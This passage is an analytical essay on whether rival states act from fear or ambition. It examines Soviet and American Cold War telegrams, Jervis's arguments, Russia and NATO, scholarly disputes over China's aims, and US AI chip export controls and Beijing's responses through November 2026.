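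The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent home a comparable document that September. In *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*, Novikov (1946) attributed American policy to "a desire for world domination", a phrase that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov underlined. Novikov's evidence was mostly military. The United States was spending $13 billion a year on its army and navy, more than ten times the 1938 figure, and planned 228 bases and radio stations in the Atlantic and 258 in the Pacific. Some were at least 10,000 kilometres from American territory, which he took as clear proof of aggressive intentions. President Truman did not endorse Churchill's speech at Fulton, Missouri, calling for an Anglo-American alliance, but Novikov thought Truman had indirectly approved it by attending.

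Both diplomats attributed the rival's policy to its nature and gave little weight to their own side's actions. Novikov saw American bases in Iceland and the Azores as preparations for aggression, but described Soviet troops in Germany and other former enemy countries as a guarantee against another attack. He also chose a convenient baseline when he counted a planned American army of one million men as a large increase. It was much larger than the army of the 1930s, but the army had numbered more than eight million in 1945.

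Kennan's telegram partly mirrored Novikov's, but Kennan could cite Soviet doctrine. Novikov had to infer a plan for domination from American budgets and bases, which a frightened country might also have wanted after Pearl Harbor.

Both telegrams were secret, but Novikov's may have been less sincere. *After WWII A Soviet View of U.S. Intentions*, an introduction to his telegram on the University of Texas history site Not Even Past, notes that he may have been writing what his superiors wanted to read. An ambassador under Stalin had strong reasons to do so. The telegram is therefore a better guide to what Moscow rewarded than to what Novikov believed, though what Moscow rewarded perhaps matters more.

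### Jervis on the Cold War

Robert Jervis, who did more than almost anyone to explain how frightened states provoke each other, argued in a 2001 essay that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Gavin recalls reading the essay three or four times before accepting that this was its conclusion. Jervis admits in *Psychology and Security* that he has given different answers to the question over the years.

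Jervis's essay sets out what the archives should show if the Cold War was a security dilemma. Both sides should have been preoccupied with defence, regretted the strife, and welcomed ways to stabilise the status quo. Fear of being exploited, more than the actual disputes, should have held them back. Jervis thinks this description fits American leaders fairly well, since they would gladly have kept the world as it stood at the end of the Second World War, but he doesn't think it fits Soviet leaders.

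In the autumn of 1945, before the United States had adopted containment, Stalin and Molotov were already telling each other that the Americans and British were hostile and duplicitous. The former foreign minister Maxim Litvinov privately told an American journalist in 1946 that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands. Jervis doubts that Stalin would have felt secure unless the United States withdrew from Western Europe and the continent was too weak to oppose him. Like Kennan, he thinks Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his rule, which left Stalin with little reason to want reassurance.

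His successors were less suspicious but no more attached to the status quo. At Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that communism would triumph as a matter of historical development and that conflict was inevitable if the United States tried to stop it. Six years later, in a secret memorandum the Politburo adopted, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote that Washington was trying to preserve the status quo and prevent communism from spreading, "which is, of course, impossible". Because Gromyko repeated in secret what Khrushchev had told Kennedy, it is hard to dismiss the ideology as a pose.

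Soviet behaviour under pressure also fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model. According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Stalin believed by the early 1950s that the United States was preparing for all-out war. Jervis observes that this fear made Stalin more cautious. He approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 because he was convinced the Americans would not resist.

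Jervis treats the United States as an active participant in the rivalry. From 1948 its official aim was to reduce Soviet power and influence, and he concedes that its efforts to exploit opportunities had the same effect as expansionism, even though fear motivated them. He calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for security but neither can get it, because each feels threatened by the other's system or by changes that neither controls. A conciliatory gesture can clear up mistrust, but it can't do much about these threats.

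He does find an ordinary security dilemma in the arms competition from the mid-1960s. Soviet leaders kept a larger army in Eastern Europe than they needed and arranged it for attack. Western planners assumed the worst and expanded their nuclear options, although the Soviet archives have so far revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe. Professional jargon made the problem worse. Lebow and Stein write that Soviet officers discussed how they might fight a war in the journal *Military Thought*, and Western analysts misused these discussions as evidence that Moscow intended to start one.

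One weakness in the argument is that Jervis comes close to treating acceptance of the status quo as the test of whether a state seeks only security. The United States could pass that test more easily because the status quo in 1945 suited it very well. A weaker state that wants changes to make itself safer could fail without being greedy. Jervis acknowledges this in general terms, and he also says that even complete archives might not reveal how Moscow would have responded to a more generous American policy. His conclusion seems strongest for Stalin's last years and weakest for the 1970s.

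### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, provided the kind of evidence that had been missing. He stopped nuclear tests that August and did not resume them for a year and a half, though the United States continued testing. In December 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He began to withdraw from Afghanistan in May 1988. That December he told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

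These acts met Kydd's condition for a revealing gesture far better than earlier Soviet peace campaigns had, because a government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed the tanks. American rhetoric also changed. In 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". When a reporter in Moscow asked him about the phrase in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another time and another era.

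The dates only partly fit this account. Reagan softened his tone in a January 1984 speech, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and disowned the phrase six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts at the United Nations. The cuts can't have caused his change of mind, though the missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan may have. Other Americans took longer to persuade. In January 1989 the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. President Bush did not speak of moving "beyond containment" until that May. An observer with an inherent bad faith model would have taken even longer to persuade.

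Soviet leaders became much less hostile while American military spending was close to its highest level since the Vietnam War, so relief from pressure can't explain the change. Historians disagree about what does. Some credit the pressure itself, which they say made the old policy too expensive, while others, including Raymond Garthoff, look almost entirely to changes inside the Soviet Union. On either account, the leadership's goals changed. Jervis thinks it no coincidence that the Cold War ended only after Gorbachev had stopped seeing world politics as a class struggle.

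A revisionist would reply that Washington kept raising its demands until the Soviet Union collapsed, and that Gorbachev's experience taught later Russian leaders not to make concessions. This can't be true of the whole period, since the United States also signed arms treaties, but it helps explain the view many Russians came to hold of the next rivalry.

### Russia and NATO

NATO admitted three former Soviet allies in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including the Baltic states. It declared at its Bucharest summit in April 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, without saying when. Vladimir Putin denounced American unilateralism at Munich in 2007, fought Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022.

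The security-dilemma reading is that NATO expanded to make Europe stable, but Russia, which has no natural barriers to its west, saw a military bloc approaching. American diplomats had informally assured Moscow in 1990 that NATO would not expand eastwards, which made the expansion look like bad faith. John Mearsheimer argues that any great power would have reacted as Russia did in Ukraine in 2014. Kennan called enlargement a "tragic mistake". In 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, privately warned Washington that Ukrainian membership was the brightest of red lines for the Russian elite, not only for Putin.

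Other scholars think Putin wants to restore an empire. They point out that he claimed in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and that he compared himself in a June 2022 speech to Peter the Great recovering Russian land. Stephen Sestanovich adds that NATO was disarming as it grew. The United States had about 300,000 troops in Europe at the end of the Cold War and fewer than 70,000 by 2014, which suggests that NATO was not preparing to attack.

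Another reading is that Putin's hostility comes from fear for his government's survival. Popular uprisings overthrew governments in Georgia in 2003 and in Ukraine in 2004 and 2014, and Putin blamed the West for them. Andrej Krickovic argues that leaders with weak institutions become aggressive abroad because they fear foreign-backed revolution. On this reading, the fear would be real, but the main threat would be a successful democracy next door, and NATO could not remove that threat by limiting its membership. Jervis describes the extreme case, in which a state feels menaced by the mere existence of others.

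The timing only partly supports the security-dilemma reading. Putin said in 2002 that Ukraine's relations with NATO were a matter for those two parties, and he complained about the 2004 enlargement but did little about it. His language became much harsher after the uprisings and the American invasion of Iraq, so enlargement was probably not the only cause.

A bigger problem is that Russia's reactions were out of proportion to NATO's moves. Finland joined in April 2023 and roughly doubled NATO's land border with Russia. Putin had said the previous summer that Finnish and Swedish membership didn't trouble him, as long as the alliance put no forces there. Yet Russia had invaded Ukraine, which had only a vague promise of membership. Russia has interests in Ukraine that it lacks in Finland, such as the naval base at Sevastopol, and in 2023 it had few troops to spare. But if NATO's expansion toward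 its borders was Russia's main grievance, we would expect a stronger reaction to Finland.

Pressure on Russia has eased only partly, and in ways that were hard for Moscow to trust. When Russia seized Crimea, Ukrainian law still barred Ukraine from joining any military bloc, although a new government had just taken power and could change the law. In February 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Ukrainian membership of NATO unrealistic, and in December President Zelensky offered to give up the application in return for security guarantees. Russia still demanded that Ukraine hand over the part of the Donetsk region that Russian troops had not captured. Moscow may have regarded Western guarantees as NATO membership under another name, but its demand for more land is hard to explain by fear of the alliance alone.

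Before 2022, Russia's behaviour didn't clearly fit either account. A purely defensive Russia would have reacted only to Western moves near its borders, while one determined to build an empire would have taken more than Crimea and a few enclaves. The attempt to capture Kyiv makes imperial aims considerably more likely, but it doesn't show that Russia already had them in 2002. Long confrontation may have helped to form them. Historians won't be able to say much more until the Kremlin opens its files.

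### Results, and why these cases are famous

| Rivalry | Timing | Proportion | Relief | Private record | Likely mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain and Germany to 1914** | Hostile words and the fleet came before the agreements with France and Russia | Unclear | Concessions brought short calms, and warmer relations after 1912 did not prevent war | Ambition and fear of decline together | Mixed, with ambition first |
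| **Germany in the 1930s** | Aims came before the pressure of 1939 | Demands grew as restrictions fell | Clear failure | Plans for conquest | Mostly intrinsic |
| **Japan in 1940–41** | Expansion came before the oil embargo, the decision for war after it | Strong response to the embargo | Not properly tried | Fear of running out of oil, and refusal to leave China | Intrinsic expansion, largely reactive decision for war |
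| **Soviet Union** | Deep suspicion came before containment | Pressure often produced caution | No clean test, and hostility fell in the 1980s under high pressure | Distrust, and confidence that communism would spread | Largely intrinsic, with a reactive arms race |
| **Russia and NATO** | Complaints followed enlargement but hardened after uprisings and Iraq | Weak, since Finland drew a milder reaction than Ukraine | Partial, and territorial demands continued | Mostly closed | Mixed, with imperial aims likelier since 2022 |

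The table probably makes rivals look more intrinsically hostile than they are on average. People remember these cases because they ended in war or lasted for decades, and aggressors are likely to be overrepresented among such cases. Suppose 80 of every 100 rivals under pressure are frightened and 20 are greedy, and that 5% of the frightened ones and 40% of the greedy ones end up at war. That gives four wars with frightened rivals and eight with greedy ones, so someone who studied only the wars would conclude that two thirds of rivals are greedy, when only a fifth are.

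The private records have a similar bias. Historians know so much about the German and Japanese governments because both lost and the victors read their files, whereas governments that quietly made peace have had less reason to open theirs.

Past rivalries have faded after both firmness and concession. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France backed down. Crowe used this to argue that firmness works, since France was sullen for a while and then became a friend. He said less about the bargain of 1904, in which France gave Britain a free hand in Egypt in return for one in Morocco. Britain also gave way to the United States in 1896, agreeing to arbitrate a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana after the United States threatened war. American hostility to Britain declined over the next few years, but this concession is far less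 well known than the one at Munich.

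## The dispute over China's aims

The argument about what China wants relies mostly on what the Communist Party has published. Historians of the 1930s can read what Hitler told his generals, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership has a similar record for Xi Jinping. Some scholars think the Chinese government wants to keep its borders and stay in power, and turns hostile mainly when it feels threatened. Others think it has long planned to take America's place. Easing the pressure on China ought to calm it if its aims are limited, but could help it if it means to displace the United States.

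This question often gets little attention in American debate. Scobell and He (2026) complain that analysts disagree about how dangerous China is but share "an obsession with Chinese capabilities" and think too little about what Beijing intends to do with them.

### Three phrases in the party's own words

In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) tested the common view in Washington that China seeks global dominance and more territory. They traced three phrases through about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. Their main sources were these speeches, those of other senior officials, the *People's Daily*, and the party magazine *Qiushi*.

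One disputed word is "struggle" (*douzheng*), which can sound like a call to arms. According to CSIS's *Dare to Fight or Dare to Struggle?*, some translators render one of Xi's slogans as "dare to fight", and an essay in *Foreign Affairs* used that wording as evidence that he was preparing for war. A review of the study, published by the China podcast Sinica, reports that the word overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty. An analyst who counted every use of it as a threat to the United States would therefore misread many speeches about domestic problems.

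The other two phrases were "the East is rising and the West is declining" and "no intention to replace the United States". *What China Doesn't Want*, a shorter article that Kang and his co-authors published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, reports that the line about East and West had appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. The article interprets the line as describing a trend, not a goal, and says that Xi often follows it by saying that China does not intend to change or replace the United States. In an internal speech in 2023, Xi used the line to praise his domestic policies as a model of growth for developing countries, but said that the model could not be exported.

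They also found that cooperation was the main theme of the 176 speeches in which Xi mentioned the United States between 2012 and 2024. In a close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, they found no stated wish for China to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

Kang and his co-authors conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". As evidence that the aims are enduring, they quote Li Hongzhang, who told Japan while negotiating for the Qing dynasty in 1895 that Taiwan was a province and could not be ceded. They argue that the aims are limited because the Qing empire once covered 13 million square kilometres, while China covers 9.42 million today and does not claim the rest. In the 1960s, Beijing gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby to settle its border with North Korea. It signed border treaties with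 Vietnam in 1999 and 2000.

These settlements are better evidence than the speeches, because China gave something up. But the political scientist Taylor Fravel has found that China mostly compromised over territory when its rulers faced unrest at home and needed their neighbours' help. If so, the concessions of the 1960s may be weak evidence of the aims of a much more secure government.

Kang and his co-authors write that China often threatens other countries, such as South Korea and Australia, after events that seem to endanger its core interests, which would make much of its hostility reactive. They also call the American military build-up in the Pacific unnecessary and counterproductive. But their counts of the themes Chinese leaders talk about can't show whether the talk becomes more hostile when Washington adds pressure.

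### Doshi's three strategies

The contrary case also rests on party texts. *The long game* (Doshi, 2021) argues that China has been trying to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War, first in Asia and now worldwide. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, built a database of published memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. Many of them describe closed meetings, so they are closer to a private record than newspapers are, though party editors probably decided much of what they include.

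In Doshi's account, a leading power controls other states by forcing them, rewarding them, or persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising state first weakens the leader's hold over it, which he calls blunting. It then builds the same kinds of control over its neighbours, and finally does both across the world. He thinks Beijing moved from one strategy to the next when it abruptly changed its view of how powerful and threatening the United States was.

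| Strategy | What changed Beijing's view | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| **Blunting, 1989–2008** | The Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look more threatening | Bought mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles, joined regional bodies in order to stall them, sought secure access to the American market |
| **Building, 2008–2016** | The financial crisis made the United States look weaker | Invested in aircraft carriers and overseas bases, founded a regional investment bank, launched the Belt and Road Initiative |
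| **Expansion, since about 2016** | Brexit, Donald Trump's election and the pandemic made the West seem to be in retreat | Seeks leadership of international institutions, a military with global reach, and a lead in technologies such as AI |

A frightened state could have done everything in the first row. Mines and submarines that keep a foreign navy away from the coast are among the most defensive naval weapons. Doshi says that Beijing saw the United States as a near-ally against Moscow until these events turned it into the "main adversary". American sanctions after Tiananmen, and threats to withdraw China's normal trading status, showed how much damage Washington could do. So even on his account, the rivalry was partly reactive when it began.

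Yet China responded with restraint, following its guideline in those years to hide its capabilities and bide its time. If Doshi is right, fear made Beijing quieter and it grew bolder later as it gained confidence, so harsher language was a sign that it felt less threatened.

Doshi calls something a grand strategy only if the idea appears in authoritative texts, the state has institutions able to carry it out, and the state's behaviour matches. This test is stricter than relying on words alone, but behaviour can fit more than one aim. Doshi treats the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, as a foundation for Chinese hegemony, while Kang and his co-authors say Beijing launched it because China's construction industries had more capacity than they could use at home.

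Doshi is most convincing about Asia, where the evidence from weapons and from texts agrees, and less convincing about China's global aims. He says that parts of China's global strategy are visible in Xi's speeches, then describes an America reduced to a "deindustrialized, English-speaking version of a Latin American republic". But that phrase comes from an essay by the American writer Michael Lind. Doshi also concedes that authoritative Chinese sources describe the future order in less sweeping terms than popular writers do.

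### The letters of 2026

In the summer of 2026, *International Security* printed four letters about the study and a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, *Correspondence*). The letters came from Doshi, from Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall jointly, from Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, and from Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University.

Ghiselli and Hall object to counting how often a term appears. Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms such as "certain countries" or "hegemonism", so a search for its name will miss many of the attacks. If Xi named the United States in 60 friendly speeches and referred to it only as "certain countries" in 40 hostile ones, the search would find only the friendly speeches. The 176 speeches may have been selected in much the same way.

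A statement can also matter more than its frequency suggests. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In a count of themes this is one speech among many, but foreign newspapers reported it widely because Xi so rarely accused the United States by name.

Raw counts also don't account for changes in how much foreign news a newspaper prints. A study of the *People's Daily* for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found that its yearly output of articles on foreign affairs fell from more than 14,000 to fewer than 7,000 after 2013. If 70 of those articles contained a hostile phrase each year, the count would have stayed flat while their share doubled from 0.5% to 1%. The same research found that Chinese readers were hearing less about America,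 so a low number of hostile references may partly reflect the drop in foreign coverage.

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, makes a more basic objection, that the data show only what China says it wants. He notes that Kang and his co-authors admit they can't know whether the stated goals are "empty rhetoric". They argued in the original article that the words at least show what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that a government may want its people to believe something it doesn't believe itself.

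### Whether peaceful words are evidence

Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the study, offers a better reason to take China's words seriously. Many Western analysts treat Chinese threats as sincere and Chinese assurances as lies, and the post asks what principle justifies believing one and not the other. It adds that a message repeated in schools, party training and the nightly news constrains the government, because visibly contradicting it would damage the government politically.

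The first point is fair, since Dulles read Soviet statements in this lopsided way. But threats and assurances aren't equally informative just because they are judged by the same standard. One reader replied to the post that hardly any country announces that it wants hegemony before pursuing it, and that aggressive powers prefer to talk of reclaiming lost territory or reuniting a people. If so, a disclaimer of hegemony is as uninformative about a state's aims as a routine denunciation, and the absence of declared global ambitions from the 290 speeches is weak evidence too.

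A promise never to attack anyone constrains a government least when it matters most, because the government can go to war and call it defence. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and still describes the campaign as a counterattack in self-defence. Chinese schools teach that Taiwan is part of China, so the government could use force there without seeming to break its promise.

The domestic message is not mainly peaceful either. Hope (2026), in *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach*, finds that the *People's Daily* has recently taken an uncompromising line in its coverage of foreign affairs, often at odds with what the party tells foreigners. The newspaper depicts the United States as a dangerous power in decline and treats countries aligned with it as suspect. An article can express these views without using the phrase about East and West, so the count of 32 articles understates how common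 the idea is. However, a state that feared the United States would also call it dangerous, and calling it a declining power does not prove that China wants to take its place.

Some of this coverage is meant for a domestic audience. According to the Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, state media portray America as a hegemon that harms others, a society with poor values and a country in decline, partly to make the party's own system look better. The party would still find that comparison useful even if Washington lifted every restriction.

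### Limited aims and a war over Taiwan

Kang and his co-authors count Taiwan among the places that the rest of the region accepts as Chinese, and so call China a status quo power. Whether that description fits depends on whether "status quo" refers to diplomatic positions or to who governs the island. Many governments have diplomatic formulas that avoid challenging Beijing's claim, and the United States acknowledges the claim without endorsing it. But the Communist government, in power since 1949, has never governed Taiwan, and taking control of it would change who rules 23 million people.

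They also say that Chinese leaders would want unification even if Taiwan had no military or economic value. If so, fear of attack can't be the whole reason for China's claim to the island. On this issue China wants more than its own security, which makes it a greedy state in the technical sense, even if its aims elsewhere are modest and its leaders sincerely believe that Taiwan is already theirs. Limited aims make a Chinese attack on the Philippines or Vietnam less likely, but they do much less to rule out a war over Taiwan, which is the war American planners mostly prepare for.

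A stronger military can make a government more aggressive without changing its aims. T.wai, an Italian institute where Ghiselli is a research fellow, quotes a claim from the debate that even if Beijing's goals are unchanged, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen" along with its capabilities. According to the quoted passage, the study seriously overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours. In March 2024, for example, the Chinese coast guard injured sailors on a Philippine supply ship with a water cannon. China had claimed those waters for decades, but it used to have far fewer ships to enforce the claim.

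A small calculation shows how this works. Let a successful seizure of some territory be worth 10 to a government and a failed attempt cost it 20, and let *q* be its chance of success. If leaving things alone is worth 0, it will act only when

10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 2/3.

A weak government with a 40% chance of success will leave the territory alone. If new ships and missiles raise that chance to 75%, it will try to take the territory, even though it values the territory no more than before. If a rival then doubles the loss from failure to 40, the government will need a chance of at least 80% and will be deterred again.

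This counts against the claim by Kang and his co-authors that trying to deter China over Taiwan is more likely to provoke it. But the same calculation also supports part of their argument. Suppose Beijing expects Taiwan to leave for good, so that waiting is worth −5 instead of 0. With failure worth −20, it will now act when *q* is above one half. A government with a 60% chance of success would have waited before but would attack now. American help that makes an invasion harder should therefore reduce the danger, while gestures that suggest support for formal independence should increase it. A visit or an arms sale may look like both. Kang and his co-authors want Washington to state firmly that it would oppose a unilateral move by Taiwan. That advice is compatible with strong defences, and it provides the assurance that Schelling thought must accompany every threat.

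### What easing the pressure might do

The timing of China's hostile language doesn't settle the dispute. Xi began to speak of "great changes unseen in a century" in 2017, and Doshi reads the phrase as announcing a global strategy. The first large American tariffs came in 2018, and Carothers (2024) finds that Chinese state media turned highly critical of the United States around 2018 and 2019. The confident language therefore began before the trade war, though much of the abuse coincided with it. But Beijing could already see pressure coming in 2017, because Trump had promised tariffs during his campaign and Washington had announced a shift of forces towards Asia in 2011.

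Xi's use of "struggle" has a similarly mixed history. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping rallies China for decades-long 'struggle' to rise in global order* reports that the word appeared nearly 60 times in the summary of a speech he gave in September 2019, during the trade war, and quotes an observer who thought the leadership felt "under siege". But China Media Project's *The Party Is Struggling* (2019) found that Xi was already using the phrase "great struggle" regularly, which no top leader had done since the late 1970s. The trade war may have led him to use the word more often, but it can't be why he started. The revival is also some evidence against the view that little about China's outlook is new under Xi, even if most of the struggles he has in mind are domestic.

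If Kang and his co-authors are right that China's aims are limited, easing containment should reduce its hostility on most subjects but not change its claim to Taiwan. They have shown that limited aims are plausible, but not how China would respond if containment eased. A rival with limited aims may still have lasting grievances or find an enemy useful in domestic politics.

Doshi's account is less certain about how Beijing would respond to a concession than his policy advice might suggest. He says Beijing responds to how threatening and how powerful the United States looks. A concession could therefore calm Beijing by making the United States look less threatening, or embolden it by making the United States look weaker, probably depending on the timing. An offer made while the United States was clearly strong would be harder to mistake for retreat than one made after a defeat or a financial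 crisis. Doshi doesn't expect lasting calm either way, because he traces China's ambition to the party's nationalism. On his account, softer language after a concession might only mean that China was biding its time again.

In *What Does America Want From China?*, an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, he rejected a proposal for confrontation without limits because it risked runaway escalation.

*What Does China Want?* (Kuo, 2025) summarises a position between the two, Jessica Chen Weiss's argument that China acts abroad mainly to protect the party's rule, by making the world more accommodating to its kind of government. Such a party might be hostile to the United States partly because it fears American ideas and example. Lifting restrictions would not remove that fear, just as it would not remove Putin's fear of popular uprisings.

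The published statements support a cautious version of the study's claim better than the full one. They show little sign of a plan to conquer China's neighbours, but they don't rule out a wish to push the United States out of Asia. A policy suited to both possibilities would maintain whatever makes an attack on Taiwan likely to fail, and would first try easing measures that contribute little to Taiwan's defence. Tariffs on ordinary goods are an easy choice. Restrictions on advanced technology are a harder one, because the technology could strengthen China's forces as well as its economy, and Beijing was already trying to become self-reliant in it.

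## AI chip controls and Beijing's response

Advanced AI chips are one of the hardest things for Washington to concede in negotiations, because the same processors can recommend videos or help design missiles. The United States has repeatedly tightened its export controls on them since October 2022. Chinese officials have commented on nearly every round, so an analyst can compare what they said and did each time.

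### Why AI sharpens the security dilemma

Military AI development is hard to distinguish from civilian AI development. A satellite photograph will usually show whether a shipyard is building ferries or landing craft, but a data centre looks the same whether its owner is training a chatbot or a program that plans air strikes, and the owner can switch from one to the other overnight.

AI's power is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a crisis expecting to win. Even estimates of hardware are uncertain. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that rented foreign data centres supplied more than a third of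 China's AI computing power. In November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

An early lead might also be decisive, because a small advantage could grow very quickly if AI systems can improve their own successors. Some writers fear that the leading state could then find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that would make the rival's nuclear weapons useless. James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would still work, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

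In the assurance game, a government that expects to be permanently subjugated if it comes second in AI would race against almost any rival. It would probably see a chip ban as an attempt to make it lose.

### From suspect buyers to a whole country

A state's economic system can affect how alarming other states find its technology. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. In Kot's account, this depends partly on the technology and partly on the country that owns it, specifically how far private companies must serve the state's goals and how closely the civilian and military industries are interwoven. If a government can order a grocery company to hand over its computers, a foreign observer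 can't assume that those computers will be used only for civilian purposes.

Since the 1990s, Kot writes, American policy had been to approve exports for civilian use and deny those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. That policy required officials to know who would use a product and for what. Xi's efforts to draw more of Chinese society into national security made this harder to determine, and Washington gradually moved from blocking particular buyers to restricting exports to the whole country. The rule of 7 October 2022 applied such countrywide restrictions to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

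The two sides described this rule very differently. The Commerce Department said the Chinese military used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen later said the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. But an industry expert told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. Beijing also could not easily tell Washington's motive from the rule itself, because a rule meant to slow the Chinese army would have banned much the same chips as one meant to keep China poor.

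Kot warns that his argument rests on a single case. Another possible explanation is that American officials came to fear China for other reasons, such as its growing navy, and that this fear led them both to favour broad controls and to see every Chinese company more readily as an arm of the military. If so, China would have faced the controls even if its technology sector had been more clearly civilian.

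The latest rule partly restores the old distinction based on how chips are used. Foreign data centres need no licence to serve Chinese companies that only want to rank and recommend content. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance both recommends videos and trains advanced AI models, so an inspector would have to know which of these its rented chips were being used for.

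### Words and retaliation from 2022 to 2025

The day after the October 2022 rule, the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress" Chinese companies and keep its technological hegemony. China did little at first beyond complaining to the World Trade Organization in December. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure not to buy from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and in July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. By then the Netherlands and Japan had joined the United States with controls of their own.

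In a rare public accusation, Xi said on 6 March 2023, five months after the chip rule, that the United States was leading a campaign of containment. His accusation is better evidence of alarm than anything a spokesman said, but the chip rule may not have been the main cause. An American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon a month earlier. Xi was also speaking to delegates from private business after a very poor year for the economy, and he said that containment had brought severe challenges to China's development. Foreign pressure was a convenient explanation for slow growth, though he may also have believed it.

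China's quickest retaliation came in December 2024. The Biden administration widened its chip controls on 2 December, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99%, so the ban was a substantial measure.

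In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* reports that the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "maliciously" suppressing China, spoke of a new Cold War in technology, and said AI should not be a game for rich nations. The last remark was probably aimed at developing countries, which also faced limits under the rule. Within days the commerce ministry announced an investigation into American subsidies for older chips.

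Rare earths became China's main source of leverage against the United States in 2025. These metals are used in magnets, motors and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April China restricted exports of seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs, not to chip controls. On 29 September Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later Beijing widened its controls to cover some foreign-made products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, although it had long denounced the United States for applying its laws abroad.

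Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls and the gallium ban. The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down.

| American measure | Official Chinese words | Chinese action |
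|---|---|---|
| **Controls on chips and chipmaking tools, October 2022** | "Maliciously block and suppress", technological hegemony | Complaint to the World Trade Organization after two months, trade measures from May 2023 |
| **Wider chip curbs, December 2024** | Economic coercion | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony the next day |
| **AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025** | Malicious suppression, a new Cold War in technology | Investigation of American subsidies |
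| **Blacklisting of subsidiaries, September 2025** | Complaints that Washington kept adding restrictions during trade talks | Broad rare-earth controls ten days later, suspended after the truce |
| **Remote-access rule, November 2026** | Economic coercion, broken understandings, threat of countermeasures | No declared countermeasure by 4 December |

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

By November 2026, Trump and Xi had met twice that year, in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. At the second meeting they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi spoke at the White House of "moderate competition" and manageable differences. Xi was due to host Trump again in Shenzhen at a summit of Pacific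 economies.

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). ChinaTalk equates the limit to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which Washington sees as smuggling routes, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither Chinese ministry acknowledged the repeal in the statements that state media reported.

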